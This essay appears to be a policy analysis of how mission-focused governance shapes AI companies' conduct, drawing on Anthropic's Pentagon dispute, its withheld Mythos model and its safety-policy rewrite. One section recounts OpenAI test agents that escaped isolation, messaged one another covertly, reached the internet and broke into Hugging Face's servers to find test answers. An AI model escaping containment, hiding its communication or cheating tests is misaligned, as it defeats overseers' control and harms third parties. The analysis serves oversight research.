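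The economists found no sign that wages were declining before the new chief executive arrived, which makes it less likely that companies already planning to cut costs had chosen business graduates for that purpose. They got similar results when they looked only at cases where the previous chief executive had retired or, in Denmark, died. When a chief executive retired at an American company, a board with more MBA-holding directors was much more likely to choose a business graduate, and wages then fell by a similar amount. Mission guardians would also exert much of their influence through the leaders they appoint.

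In the Danish data, chief executives without business degrees shared the gain with workers when foreign demand for their company's products rose. A 10% rise in value added per worker raised wages by 1.7% at these companies, but wages did not rise under business graduates. *Eclipse of Rent-Sharing* (2022), the earlier version of the study, used the influence of role models on students' choice of degree to separate the effect of business education from the kind of person who chooses it, and concluded that the education was responsible. This slightly weakens the case for relying on selection, because it implies that leaders' priorities depend partly on what the people around them teach them.

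Companies survived and grew at similar rates under both kinds of manager, so competition allowed either policy. But investors preferred business graduates. Shareholders' returns were about 5% higher at companies that appointed them, and the share of listed companies' American employees who worked under a business graduate rose from 35% to 55% between 1981 and 2019.

Leaders of an AI company also need money to spare before they can act on their values. Mowshowitz calculates that Anthropic had about $131 billion on hand in October 2026, but had committed to spend roughly $800 billion on computing power. A company in that position can afford to refuse a large contract, but probably can't afford to stop growing for long.

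### What happens when one company holds back

A chief executive who raises wages knows that the workers will get the money, but one who withholds a dangerous product can't be sure that anyone will be safer, because customers may buy something similar elsewhere. If a company with 30% of a market withholds a risky product, and rivals with equally risky products take 80% of its sales, the public's exposure to the risk falls by 6% of the market (0.3 × 0.2) rather than 30%.

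The rivals' products may also be more or less risky than the one they replace. If r is their riskiness relative to the company's own product, holding back reduces exposure by 0.3 × (1 − 0.8r). This is zero when r is 1.25, so holding back makes the public less safe if the rivals' products are more than a quarter riskier. A company that could halve the risk with a safeguard and keep all its customers would do better to sell the product, since exposure would fall by 15% of the market.

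Holding back could still be worthwhile if it changes what rivals do. Suppose the company's example persuades every rival to adopt a safeguard that removes a tenth of the risk. The company's own restraint had already lowered exposure to 94% of its original level, so the safeguard lowers it by another 9.4 points. The total reduction is 15.4%, most of it from the company's influence on rivals.

Anthropic has called this kind of influence a "race to the top". Anthropic (2026) reports that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar safety frameworks within months of its publishing its first Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. California, New York and the European Union later began to require such documents. This influence depends on a company being among the leaders, because rivals and legislators pay little attention to the practices of a company that has fallen behind.

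It is hard to know how much credit Anthropic deserves for other companies' safety frameworks. The British government asked leading developers for their safety policies before an international summit in November 2023, and at another summit the next year, sixteen companies promised to publish frameworks, so OpenAI and Google had other reasons to write theirs. The practices that spread, such as testing models for dangerous abilities and filtering questions about biological weapons, were also fairly inexpensive. Anthropic concedes that its thresholds did not produce the wider agreement about risk it had hoped for, and that governments moved slowly.

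The opposing argument is that rivals take whatever a careful company gives up, which is why Fried and Reiter think guardians at one or two companies will do society little good. In an Associated Press report that ABC News published, Kreps asked whether Anthropic and OpenAI will reconsider their guardrails because of competition, including from Chinese models that anyone can download and that will probably answer whatever a user asks.

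Anthropic's early history supports this view. In 2022 it had a working version of Claude but did not release it, partly because its leaders feared starting a race. OpenAI started one anyway when it released ChatGPT that November, and Anthropic released Claude the following March. Holding Claude back may have delayed the race by a few months, but it also gave OpenAI a lead with consumers that lasted for years.

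### Refusing the Pentagon's terms

In 2025 the Pentagon signed contracts worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI. Anthropic's leaders had no general objection to military work. Amodei pointed out in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026) that Anthropic had been the first leading developer to put its models on the government's classified networks. But Anthropic's contract and the safeguards in its models barred mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon wanted the company to allow use for "any lawful purpose", according to Fortune's *Pentagon brands Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei a liar with a God complex* (2026).

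On February 26, 2026, a day before the Pentagon's deadline, Amodei replied that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience accede". Fortune's *Dario Amodei says he cannot in good conscience bow to Pentagon’s demands* (2026) reports that the government was threatening to cancel the contract and take other drastic steps. President Trump then told all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, and the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk, which can drive away defence contractors as well as the military. Nolan's *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (2026) reports that a district court largely sided with Anthropic in August, but a divided appeals court upheld the designation in September. Anthropic has asked the full court to rehear the case.

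Amodei announced the decision in his own name and defended it as a matter of conscience, risking a large loss of revenue. The Standard's *Anthropic executives say Pentagon blacklisting could hit billions in sales harm reputation* quotes a court filing in which the finance chief, Krishna Rao, estimated that hundreds of millions of dollars of revenue from defence work were at risk in 2026, and "multiple billions of dollars" across the whole business. Rao had reason to estimate high because Anthropic was asking the court to act quickly. Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Tells Judge Billions at Stake If US Shuns AI Tool* reports that the company's lawyers used the same figure at a hearing to argue for urgency.

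The company did not visibly suffer. By Mowshowitz's figures, its revenue reached $16.8 billion in the third quarter of 2026, 45% more than in the second. If the defence work was worth $500 million a year, a year of it equalled about 3% of that quarter's revenue. But Amodei could not have known in February how customers would react, and the loss he expected is better evidence of his motives than the actual loss.

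Anthropic also had commercial reasons to refuse. It depends on researchers who could easily find work elsewhere, and some might have left if it had agreed. Many customers outside the American government probably trust a supplier more if it resists pressure to assist surveillance. Claude became the most downloaded free app in Apple's American store that weekend. Amodei also argued that current models are "not reliable enough to power fully autonomous weapons". A cautious manufacturer of any product might make a similar argument, because it would get much of the blame for a failure.

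Still, the refusal is some of the better evidence that leaders' values matter. A chief executive who cared only about revenue could have accepted the Pentagon's wording, relied on its assurances, and easily defended the decision in public. According to DW, Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell said the department had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which is illegal, or in autonomous weapons that operate without human involvement.

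Within hours of the ban, OpenAI announced an agreement to supply the Pentagon's classified networks. Altman said the agreement prohibited domestic mass surveillance and kept humans responsible for the use of force. If those limits hold, Anthropic's stand may have helped make them a standard that the next supplier had to meet. If they don't, the Pentagon just changed suppliers, and the public gained very little from Anthropic's sacrifice. OpenAI also has mission guardians, so having them does not explain why one company refused and the other agreed.

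Some people who share Anthropic's concerns would still say that an elected government should decide how its armed forces use AI. Amodei accepted that military decisions belong to the government, but argued that in a few cases AI can undermine democratic values. Someone who disagrees with him might see the refusal as a small example of leaders doing too much for a mission.

### Holding back Claude Mythos Preview

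In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding and exploiting flaws in software. Through a programme called Project Glasswing, the company gave it to selected organisations so that they could repair their systems first, rather than selling it to everyone. Nolan (2026) noted in *What Anthropic’s too-dangerous-to-release AI model means for its upcoming IPO* that it was the first model Anthropic had publicly judged too risky for general release.

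Anthropic gave up about two months of general sales of its best model. South China Morning Post's *Anthropic opens powerful Mythos AI model to public* (2026) reports that on June 9 the company released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, to the public with safeguards. This kind of delay is more useful than the market example suggests, because customers had no equivalent product to switch to. While no rival has a comparable model, rivals capture almost none of the demand the leading company leaves unmet, so holding back reduces exposure by nearly the full amount.

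Defenders could also use the time. In Anthropic's *Public Benefit Report* (2026), Daniela Amodei writes that Claude was used to find more than 33,000 serious security flaws in widely used software before attackers could exploit them. This is the company's own count of flaws found, which remain dangerous until someone fixes them.

The restriction had obvious commercial attractions. Calling a model too dangerous to sell advertises its power, and Anthropic, then valued at about $380 billion, was reportedly preparing to sell shares to the public. Nolan thought the decision could pay off in the long run. The programme also gave Anthropic close contact with large companies that might become bigger customers, and with parts of a government that had just blacklisted it. A serious attack using Mythos could have led to lawsuits and new regulation. Anthropic was also short of computing power, so it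 may not have been able to serve such a large model to everyone in April anyway.

The June release is almost as informative as the delay. A week earlier, according to the blog post *Anthropic's Series H and Draft S-1 Point to a Bigger Shift* (2026), Anthropic had expanded Glasswing by about 150 organisations and warned that many other developers might have equally capable models within 6 to 12 months. If its leaders believed this, no rival was about to force them to release. They may have been satisfied with the safeguards or wanted the revenue, and an outsider could not tell which from the release alone.

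It is also unclear how much the trustees contributed. Kahn reports that they advise Anthropic's leaders on major decisions, especially those involving AI's risks, and withholding a model is such a decision. But Amodei and his colleagues had worried publicly about dangerous models for years, and could well have reached the same decision without the trustees.

### Safety promises that depend on rivals

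Two days before Amodei refused the Pentagon's terms, Anthropic withdrew its best-known safety promise. The original Responsible Scaling Policy committed the company not to train or release a model with certain dangerous abilities until it had matching safeguards, whatever other developers did. The version of February 24, 2026 replaced this promise with two lists. The first contains measures the company plans to take regardless of its rivals. The second is more ambitious, and Anthropic recommends it for the whole industry but won't follow it alone.

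Anthropic told Business Insider that it made the change because of "heightened competition" and weak regulation (Firstpost's *Anthropic no longer bound by its own AI safety pauses*). Jared Kaplan, a co-founder and the chief science officer, said it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead" (PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*). Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) argues that if one developer paused while others continued, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". In effect, the company is claiming that its rivals are enough of a greater risk to push r past the break-even point.

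Under the policy, the chief executive and a senior employee called the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting the trust, whose trustees can object but have no veto. Holden Karnofsky, who was on OpenAI's board in 2019, led the rewrite and took "significant responsibility" for it in a post titled *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. He had pushed for the change for about a year and believed it would reduce the risk from AI. He had spent much of his career directing money to charity and AI safety research, so he is unlikely to have given up a safety promise for revenue. If he was mistaken, choosing leaders for their commitment would not have prevented the mistake.

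Anthropic had an obvious commercial motive for changing its old promise, because the change left it free to keep releasing models. But the old promise also had practical problems. Anthropic found that tests could not settle whether a model had crossed a threshold, particularly for biological weapons. It also expected to need some protections that no single company could provide. The research institute RAND had concluded that security against the most capable government hackers is "currently not possible".

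The new version still contains promises to delay, but they depend on what rivals are doing.

| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
| --- | --- |
| It has a highly capable model, and clearly no rival will have one soon | To delay until it can argue strongly that it has contained the catastrophic risk |
| All rivals with such models can show strong safety measures | To delay until its own measures are at least as good |
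| A rival has a better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar cost | To make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily to delay |
| The race is close and at least one rival is careless | No specific promise to delay |

The last row describes the situation that people worried about a race fear most, and perhaps the most likely one. Anthropic says it would "strongly consider" pausing even when no promise applies. That leaves the decision to whoever is in charge, so the rewrite made the choice of leaders more important.

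A promise that depends on rivals could still help slow a race. If every developer promised to pause once the others did, and each could verify what the others were doing, they could all stop without anyone falling behind. Anthropic admits that it will often lack the information to know which situation it is in. Mowshowitz reads the prospectus as saying that Anthropic will, on its own initiative, let evaluators work inside the company, but that it treats slowing down as something for the whole industry.

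Competition also pushes Anthropic to build the "highly capable" model that triggers the first two promises. Such a model can do the work of Anthropic's whole research staff or dramatically speeds up AI progress. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic told investors that using AI to build better AI is central to its plans, and that it will lose to its rivals if it fails at this.

Outsiders disagreed about how serious the change was. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research organisation GovAI, stresses that Anthropic did not weaken any safeguard already in use, though GovAI's researchers first reacted in a way they called "rather negative". In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz reports that many close observers consider the change a broken commitment, and that some no longer trust such promises from AI companies at all. If other developers reach the same conclusion,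 Anthropic's example may now work against the company by showing that a safety promise can be withdrawn when it becomes inconvenient.

The earlier revisions can be read as a series of small concessions. In October 2024 Anthropic lengthened the interval between full assessments from three months to six. In May 2025, the month it first applied its stricter security standard, it narrowed that standard to exclude attacks by sophisticated insiders. It gave a plausible reason each time. But other changes strengthened oversight. In April 2026, for example, the trust gained the power to request outside reviews of the company's risk reports and to approve the reviewers.

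OpenAI had taken a similar step in April 2025, ten months before Anthropic's rewrite. It revised its Preparedness Framework, its policy on severe risks, so that it could adjust its safeguards if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable protections. OpenAI said that it would first confirm that the danger had changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and make sure that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.

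OpenAI's managers apply this framework, and the board's Safety and Security Committee oversees them. The provision costs the company nothing and could keep it from losing customers to a less careful rival. It could also serve the mission, since a safeguard protects few people if everyone who wants to avoid it can use another model. The public announcement is the most useful condition, because it would let outsiders dispute the decision. But OpenAI would itself judge whether a rival's release justified weaker safeguards, while that rival was taking its customers.

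### Google and the small number of cases

Google is a useful comparison because it develops equally advanced AI and has no mission guardians. In February 2025, it wrote in its safety framework that its adoption of the framework's measures might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones. That was two months before OpenAI's provision and a year before Anthropic's rewrite. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had both recently suggested that no single company could slow down without help from regulators.

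Three companies with very different structures reached much the same position within about a year. The simplest explanation is that competition matters more than who the leaders are. But committed leaders would also give up a unilateral promise if they came to believe that keeping it made the world more dangerous, so the companies' similar positions don't show that their leaders had stopped caring about the mission. Anthropic also kept its promise for longer than the others, perhaps because of its leaders' values or because the promise had not yet held it back much.

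Google, which had no guardians, also gave up defence revenue on principle in 2018, when it decided not to renew its Project Maven contract after employees protested. Anthropic's refusal in 2026 differs mainly in that its chief executive led it and the government had threatened to punish the company. In 2025, Google dropped its promise not to build AI weapons, and it is too early to know whether Anthropic's position will last longer.

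These companies also differ in ways that have nothing to do with their leaders' values. Google can pay for AI research with its advertising profits. Anthropic sells mainly to businesses, which may pay extra for a cautious supplier, while OpenAI has hundreds of millions of individual users who mostly want a helpful product. Acemoglu and colleagues could set aside such differences by following thousands of companies before and after a change of chief executive. None of the three AI developers has had a replacement leader for long enough to allow even one such comparison.

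Amodei knowingly risked severe punishment from his own government over two restrictions, which is enough to refute the claim that competition dictates everything a leading AI company does. These cases don't establish how often leaders would do the same, or whether they would if a larger share of revenue were at stake. Anthropic's leaders held firm when the issue was specific and public and the immediate loss was a small part of the business, but they gave way on an open-ended promise when keeping it could have lost them their place among the leading developers. That pattern makes sense, but it rests on two decisions made in the same week.

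The evidence about Anthropic also concerns its founders much more than the directors appointed by its trust. The policy rewrite, the refusal and the restriction of Mythos all came before April 14, 2026, when those directors first became a majority of the board. By the time Anthropic released Fable 5 in June, a resignation had ended that majority. They could not have outvoted the other directors on any of these decisions, and nobody has yet seen what they would do if they could.

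## Checking from outside whether the choice was a good one

Few people see a board make its decisions. A regulator can demand documents, an investor can read the company's filings, and an employee may hear what happened in a meeting, but most citizens know only what these people and the company choose to publish. Christiano urges people to judge AI developers by behaviour that outsiders can verify, but this is hard to do without knowing which behaviour outsiders can see and how much it reveals.

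As with pledges and sacrifices, an observation is informative if it would be common at a company with committed guardians and rare at one without them.

### Documents, seats and votes

A company's governing documents set out who can appoint, remove and overrule the guardians. Outsiders can learn more from weak documents than from strong ones. If the guardians can't stop a release, it hardly matters who they are, but guardians who are indifferent to the mission could hold office even under excellent rules. Similarly, a full board proves little, but a seat left empty for six months suggests that suitable people are scarce or that nobody is in a hurry to fill it.

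Directors' attendance is partly public. Each year, a company listed in the United States must name any director who attended fewer than 75% of meetings, and an American charity must estimate in its tax return how many hours a week each director works. These figures can expose neglect, but a director could attend every meeting without asking any difficult questions.

Recorded dissent would be better evidence, because opposing colleagues is unpleasant and directors who do it sometimes lose their seats. Boards rarely publish their votes, but if a director of a listed company resigns over a disagreement about how it is run, the company must announce this within four business days and describe the disagreement. This rule has applied to Anthropic's directors, but not its trustees, since its public offering. It will apply to OpenAI only if OpenAI sells shares to the public. Even where the rule applies,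 the public will not see the dissent of a director who stays on and loses every vote.

Outsiders can learn more from release decisions, because delaying a product costs money. OpenAI's chief executive makes these decisions unless the Safety and Security Committee steps in. Zico Kolter, who chairs the committee, testified in the Musk trial that it had formally requested a delay twice. It had also caused other delays by asking for more data before its final review, and Kolter said management had not resisted.

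Not For Private Gain (2026) calls this encouraging. The review is by five critics of OpenAI's restructuring, from the advocacy groups Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology and Encode AI. The delays are the best public evidence that OpenAI's guardians change what the company does. But the public doesn't know when the committee asked for them, or why. A delay could be two days to finish paperwork or two months to fix a dangerous ability. The lack of resistance could mean that managers respect the committee, or that it asked only for things they could easily give.

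### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that the company was testing how well several models, some unreleased, could exploit software flaws, and had reduced their safeguards for the test. OpenAI had meant to isolate the AI agents, copies of the models working on separate tasks, from the internet and from one another. But the agents found flaws in a service that stored software packages, used the service to leave one another messages and reach the internet, and searched Hugging Face's servers for the test's answers. Not For Private Gain reports that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that around 700 took part in the attack.

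The weeks before the attack show more about OpenAI's oversight than the attack does. The agents' first message dates from May 12. In late May, a team at OpenAI noticed an agent using the message board and reaching the internet without permission, but the people who later handled the problem did not know how important this was. On June 27, staff linked suspicious activity to the test and advised that stopping it "was not required". The agents crashed an internal server on July 4, and OpenAI repaired it and resumed testing within days. The attack on Hugging Face followed that week. OpenAI has automated monitors that read a model's written reasoning, but it did not run them on these tests. It later found that they would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in.

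Much less is known about what the board did. In its first statement, on July 21, OpenAI (2026) wrote that the Safety and Security Committee was overseeing the review of the incident and receiving regular briefings on new security controls. OpenAI's longer summary in August did not mention the committee, and the company has not disclosed whether the committee knew about the warnings in May and June. If it knew and did nothing, the guardians failed, but if managers never told it, the guardians may have been willing to act, and choosing more committed people would not have helped.

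OpenAI's response was expensive. It paused an important stage of training for its newest models, moved staff to security and safety work, and kept its largest planned training run on hold until late August. These steps are better evidence than an apology, but they don't show much about the company's motives, because any company whose product had just broken into someone else's computers would have good legal and commercial reasons to pause. It is also unclear whether the committee required the pause or management chose it.

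OpenAI also published a 37-page technical report, and on the same day two independent research organizations, METR and Redwood Research, published a 91-page analysis. But Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) notes that OpenAI had asked them to examine only the events of July 7 to 13. OpenAI may have chosen that period innocently, since it covers most of the attack, but it leaves out the early warnings, which an outsider would most want investigated independently.

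The law probably would not have forced OpenAI to reveal any of this. The incident probably fell below the reporting thresholds in California, Illinois and New York, according to *The OpenAI/Hugging Face Incident*, an analysis by the policy research institute IAPS. OpenAI deserves some credit for publishing as much as it did. But Hugging Face had already announced the break-in and gone to the police, so OpenAI could hardly have kept quiet for long.

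California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI and the OpenAI Foundation in November 2026. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that they misled the public about safety and tested dangerous models without proper oversight. It says OpenAI admitted to Bonta's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, then refused to give details of all the incidents. It also says OpenAI claimed it learned of its loss of control only after Hugging Face told it about the attack. But in July, OpenAI had written that its own security team discovered the activity.

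These are allegations, and no court has ruled on them. But the figure of 80 suggests that a regulator with subpoenas can learn much more than someone who reads the company's blog. Because Bonta also sued the Foundation, its directors may have to explain under oath what they knew and when.

### Three dismissed researchers

Employees who object to a company's conduct are often the first to know that something is wrong, so how the company treats them affects how much anyone else can find out. The Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* describes a letter sent after the attack, in which a group of state attorneys general asked OpenAI, among other things, to protect employees from retaliation for reporting unlawful or harmful conduct.

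In early October, news broke that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Chan, 2026) gives both sides' accounts. OpenAI said an investigation had found that "they violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". It called this a breach of trust and said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", but gave no details.

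Korbak said he was told he was dismissed for how he had communicated with METR, which OpenAI had brought in to investigate the attack. He said that talking to METR was his job. Balesni had been working with other companies to preserve humans' ability to monitor AI systems. According to the researchers' open letter, he had taken care to remove sensitive details from what he shared. Balesni believes OpenAI dismissed the three for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests.

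Both accounts could be partly true. The three researchers may have broken a real rule, and OpenAI may have enforced it more strictly because the researchers were telling outsiders about safety problems. To judge this, outsiders would need to know what the rule was, what the researchers had shared, and whether OpenAI had also dismissed people whose reasons for sharing similar material were commercial. OpenAI may have good grounds for keeping some of this private, such as protecting trade secrets, but then outsiders can't check its account.

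Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Fired Safety Researchers Deny Misconduct* (2026), a blog post relaying other outlets' reports, lists the Safety and Security Committee among the letter's recipients. As one of the guardians, the committee could ask a law firm with no other ties to OpenAI to review the case, then publish the conclusion without the confidential material. A finding against management would be strong evidence of independence, but one in its favour would also be useful because employees would learn what they may safely say to an outside evaluator. The researchers fear that their former colleagues are now afraid to speak openly. If so, the public will hear about fewer problems even if just as many occur.

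### Evaluators inside the company

In September 2026, Anthropic promised to give independent evaluators the same access to the company that its employees have, and Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. OpenAI signed agreements with four organizations in November. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names them as Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce.

Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes its part of the programme, in which six Apollo staff will work inside OpenAI for four months, studying whether models try to undermine the methods people use to control them. OpenAI has agreed that Apollo may publicly explain the limits of its access. That term is valuable because evaluators who can't disclose what they weren't allowed to examine may give the impression that there was nothing more to examine.

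The access falls well short of an employee's. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026) that only two of the four organizations seem able to talk to employees, and that none can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. If an employee whom OpenAI has not approved in advance contacts Apollo's evaluators, the evaluators must tell OpenAI before any substantive conversation, so an employee worried about losing their job would probably not contact them. OpenAI answered that no standards exist yet for such programmes, that evaluators can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

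In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) praises OpenAI for voluntarily choosing credible partners but concludes that it has not kept Altman's promise. Both judgments seem fair. The more informative test will come when an evaluator finds something embarrassing and wants to publish it.

### OpenAI's first year under the conditions

Two groups of critics have checked whether OpenAI is meeting the conditions that two attorneys general placed on its restructuring. Not For Private Gain reviewed 20 conditions in September 2026. Its lawyers follow OpenAI closely, but they could confirm compliance with only five. They presumed compliance with eight more because no public information suggested otherwise. They judged three potentially breached, one partly met and one uncertain, and the other two were not yet due.

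One of the three potential breaches concerns the rule that directors consider only the mission on safety and security issues. OpenAI has not said publicly which decisions it thinks the rule covers. Another concerns the resources that the company must give the Foundation. The critics found no public sign that the Foundation has staff to oversee the company, though it has hired people to make grants. The members of its safety committee work part-time. At the Musk trial, Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, called the Foundation a "grantmaking organization" and the company the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety". He was answering a question about research staff, so he may not have meant that the Foundation leaves safety to the company.

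The remaining potential breach concerns the independence of the company's directors. Altman is the only director in its management, but the critics point out that a majority have other ties to its business, and that the banks run by the two chiefs who joined the boards in July are significant customers of OpenAI.

The other review, *OpenAI Report Card*, comes from critics who had written to Bonta in May 2026 that the board structure lacked safeguards for independent oversight. They are separate from Not For Private Gain, which they cite as an outside watchdog. Their card reviews the first year and concludes that OpenAI met the minimum requirements for nonprofit control "but not the intent". Nine of the Foundation's eleven directors also sit on the company's board. The card adds a $20 billion contract with the chip maker Cerebras to the known conflicts of interest. Altman, Greg Brockman and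 the director Adam D'Angelo all own shares in Cerebras. The card also reports that OpenAI has dissolved four safety teams in about two years.

The card is useful as a collection of facts, but it calls expecting OpenAI to put its mission first "never realistic", and that view shapes nearly all of its interpretations. For example, the conditions required the Foundation to add a second director who does not sit on the company's board. It appointed Christiano about six weeks before the deadline, which the card describes as barely meeting the requirement and compares to a public relations move. The timing, soon after the attack on Hugging Face, suggests that public pressure played a part. But the Foundation could have met the condition with someone far less likely to cause trouble.

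OpenAI's conditions also require it to report publicly on its progress toward the mission at least once a year. Not For Private Gain asks that the first report explain when the safety committee has delayed a model, how it learned of incidents, and what staff and money it has. OpenAI could report most of this without revealing anything useful to a competitor.

Another way to judge a company's commitment is to compare its voluntary promises with those that carry a penalty. Under California law, a large AI developer must publish a safety framework and can face fines for breaking it. In May 2026, OpenAI published its Frontier Governance Framework for this purpose. It is narrower than the company's older Preparedness Framework, which commits OpenAI to stop developing a model once it reaches a critical level of dangerous ability. Critics found no such commitment in the new framework, which also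 makes testing by outsiders optional. The gap suggests which promises OpenAI was sure it could keep, but it doesn't prove bad faith, because a lawyer for any company would advise promising less where there are fines.

Enforcement depends on someone noticing a breach. *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) reports a claim by the Midas Project, a watchdog group, that OpenAI had not published risk assessments it had committed to, including for loss of control. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the company is rewriting its Preparedness Framework. OpenAI had promised to review the framework at least once a year, but had not updated it since April 2025.

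### The same checks at Anthropic

Anthropic's governing documents are now easier to examine than OpenAI's. In early October 2026, loops was still asking Anthropic to publish the trust agreement and a separate voting agreement, which might have required the trust to choose its directors in certain ways. The prospectus made the trust agreement public and revealed the founders' special share and the employees' vote. An outsider can now work out fairly well who could win a dispute.

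It is much harder to tell whether there have been any disputes, because outsiders cannot see how the trustees vote, what they advise, or how often Anthropic's leaders take the advice. The company must notify the trust before certain major actions, such as transferring a sufficiently capable model to someone else, but it is still unclear who has the final say on releasing a dangerous model. The few visible signs of how the trustees work include long vacancies on both the trust and the board, which are not encouraging.

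Not For Private Gain notes that some of Anthropic's models also gained unauthorized access to other organizations' systems during testing, though it considers OpenAI's incident arguably the most serious. Anthropic published an account of three such cases nine days after OpenAI admitted its part in the Hugging Face attack. In October the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces American consumer protection law, demanded documents about safety incidents from both companies. As with OpenAI's safety committee, the public does not know when Anthropic's trustees heard about these incidents or what they did.

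Access for outside evaluators is a better sign. Two weeks before Anthropic's shares began trading, METR published an assessment of how much the company was using AI to speed up developing new models. NPR reports that the assessment raised concern about how close leading companies are to AI that can build more powerful AI without human help. A company that cared only about the share sale might have preferred to keep such a finding quiet for another month, though some investors may have found it attractive.

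If the trustees use their power to request outside reviews of Anthropic's risk reports and publish a critical result, they will give outsiders a kind of evidence they now lack.

### Grades for governance

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of advanced AI, tries to make such comparisons systematic in its AI Safety Index. The institute collects public documents and companies' answers to a questionnaire, and independent experts use them to grade each company in six areas. The governance and accountability area covers a company's legal structure and whistleblower arrangements. In the December 2025 edition, Anthropic and OpenAI each received a C+ overall and Google DeepMind a C. Anthropic ranked first for governance.

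Such grades help find gaps, and a low one may embarrass a company into publishing a missing policy. But the experts can only grade what they can read. The July 2025 edition named OpenAI as the only company to have published its full whistleblowing policy. Fifteen months later, outsiders could learn little from that policy about whether OpenAI had treated three researchers fairly. The index would also give Anthropic the same credit for its trust whether the trustees were brave or timid. Better documents are worthwhile, but a company can write them and raise its grade without anyone caring more about the mission.

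### When guardians are silent

Outsiders usually see guardians do nothing. The guardians may be captured, meaning that they have come to side with management on every important question. They may be persuading managers in private to change plans before anything reaches a vote. Or nothing may have happened yet that required them to step in. Kolter's testimony shows that private influence is possible, because the public learned only through a lawsuit that his committee had delayed models.

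Suppose an observer thinks it equally likely that the guardians are captured, not yet needed, or effective in private. In the first two cases, a year is certain to pass without any public sign of intervention. In the third, the chance is 80%. After a year without such a sign, the probability that the guardians are captured rises only from 33% to 36% (1 ÷ 2.8), so the observer has learned very little about whether they are.

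Silence from the guardians is stronger evidence of capture after a serious incident, because they clearly had something to do. Suppose they are either captured or effective, with equal probability, and that captured guardians would never leave a public sign, while effective ones would have only a 30% chance of leaving none. If no sign appears, the probability that they are captured rises from 50% to 77% (1 ÷ 1.3). The numbers are invented, but they show why outsiders should pay most attention in the months after something goes wrong. Guardians who work in private could remove much of the doubt by publishing, after a delay, how often they intervened and why.

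| What outsiders see | What they can reasonably conclude |
| --- | --- |
| Governing documents that give the guardians little power | The guardians' motives hardly matter |
| A guardian's seat that stays empty for many months | Suitable people are scarce, or filling the seat is not a priority |
| A costly delay that the guardians required, with published reasons | The guardians can and will put the mission first |
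| A costly delay with no account of who decided | Someone at the company accepted the cost, perhaps for commercial reasons |
| Testing that continues after warnings | Managers took too much risk, or the warnings did not reach the right people |
| The dismissal of staff who raised concerns, with no independent review | Outsiders will probably hear about fewer problems in future |
| Outside evaluators who publish unwelcome findings | The company tolerates real scrutiny |
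| No visible intervention in a quiet year | Almost nothing |
| No visible intervention after a serious incident | The guardians are probably captured, uninformed or too weak to act |
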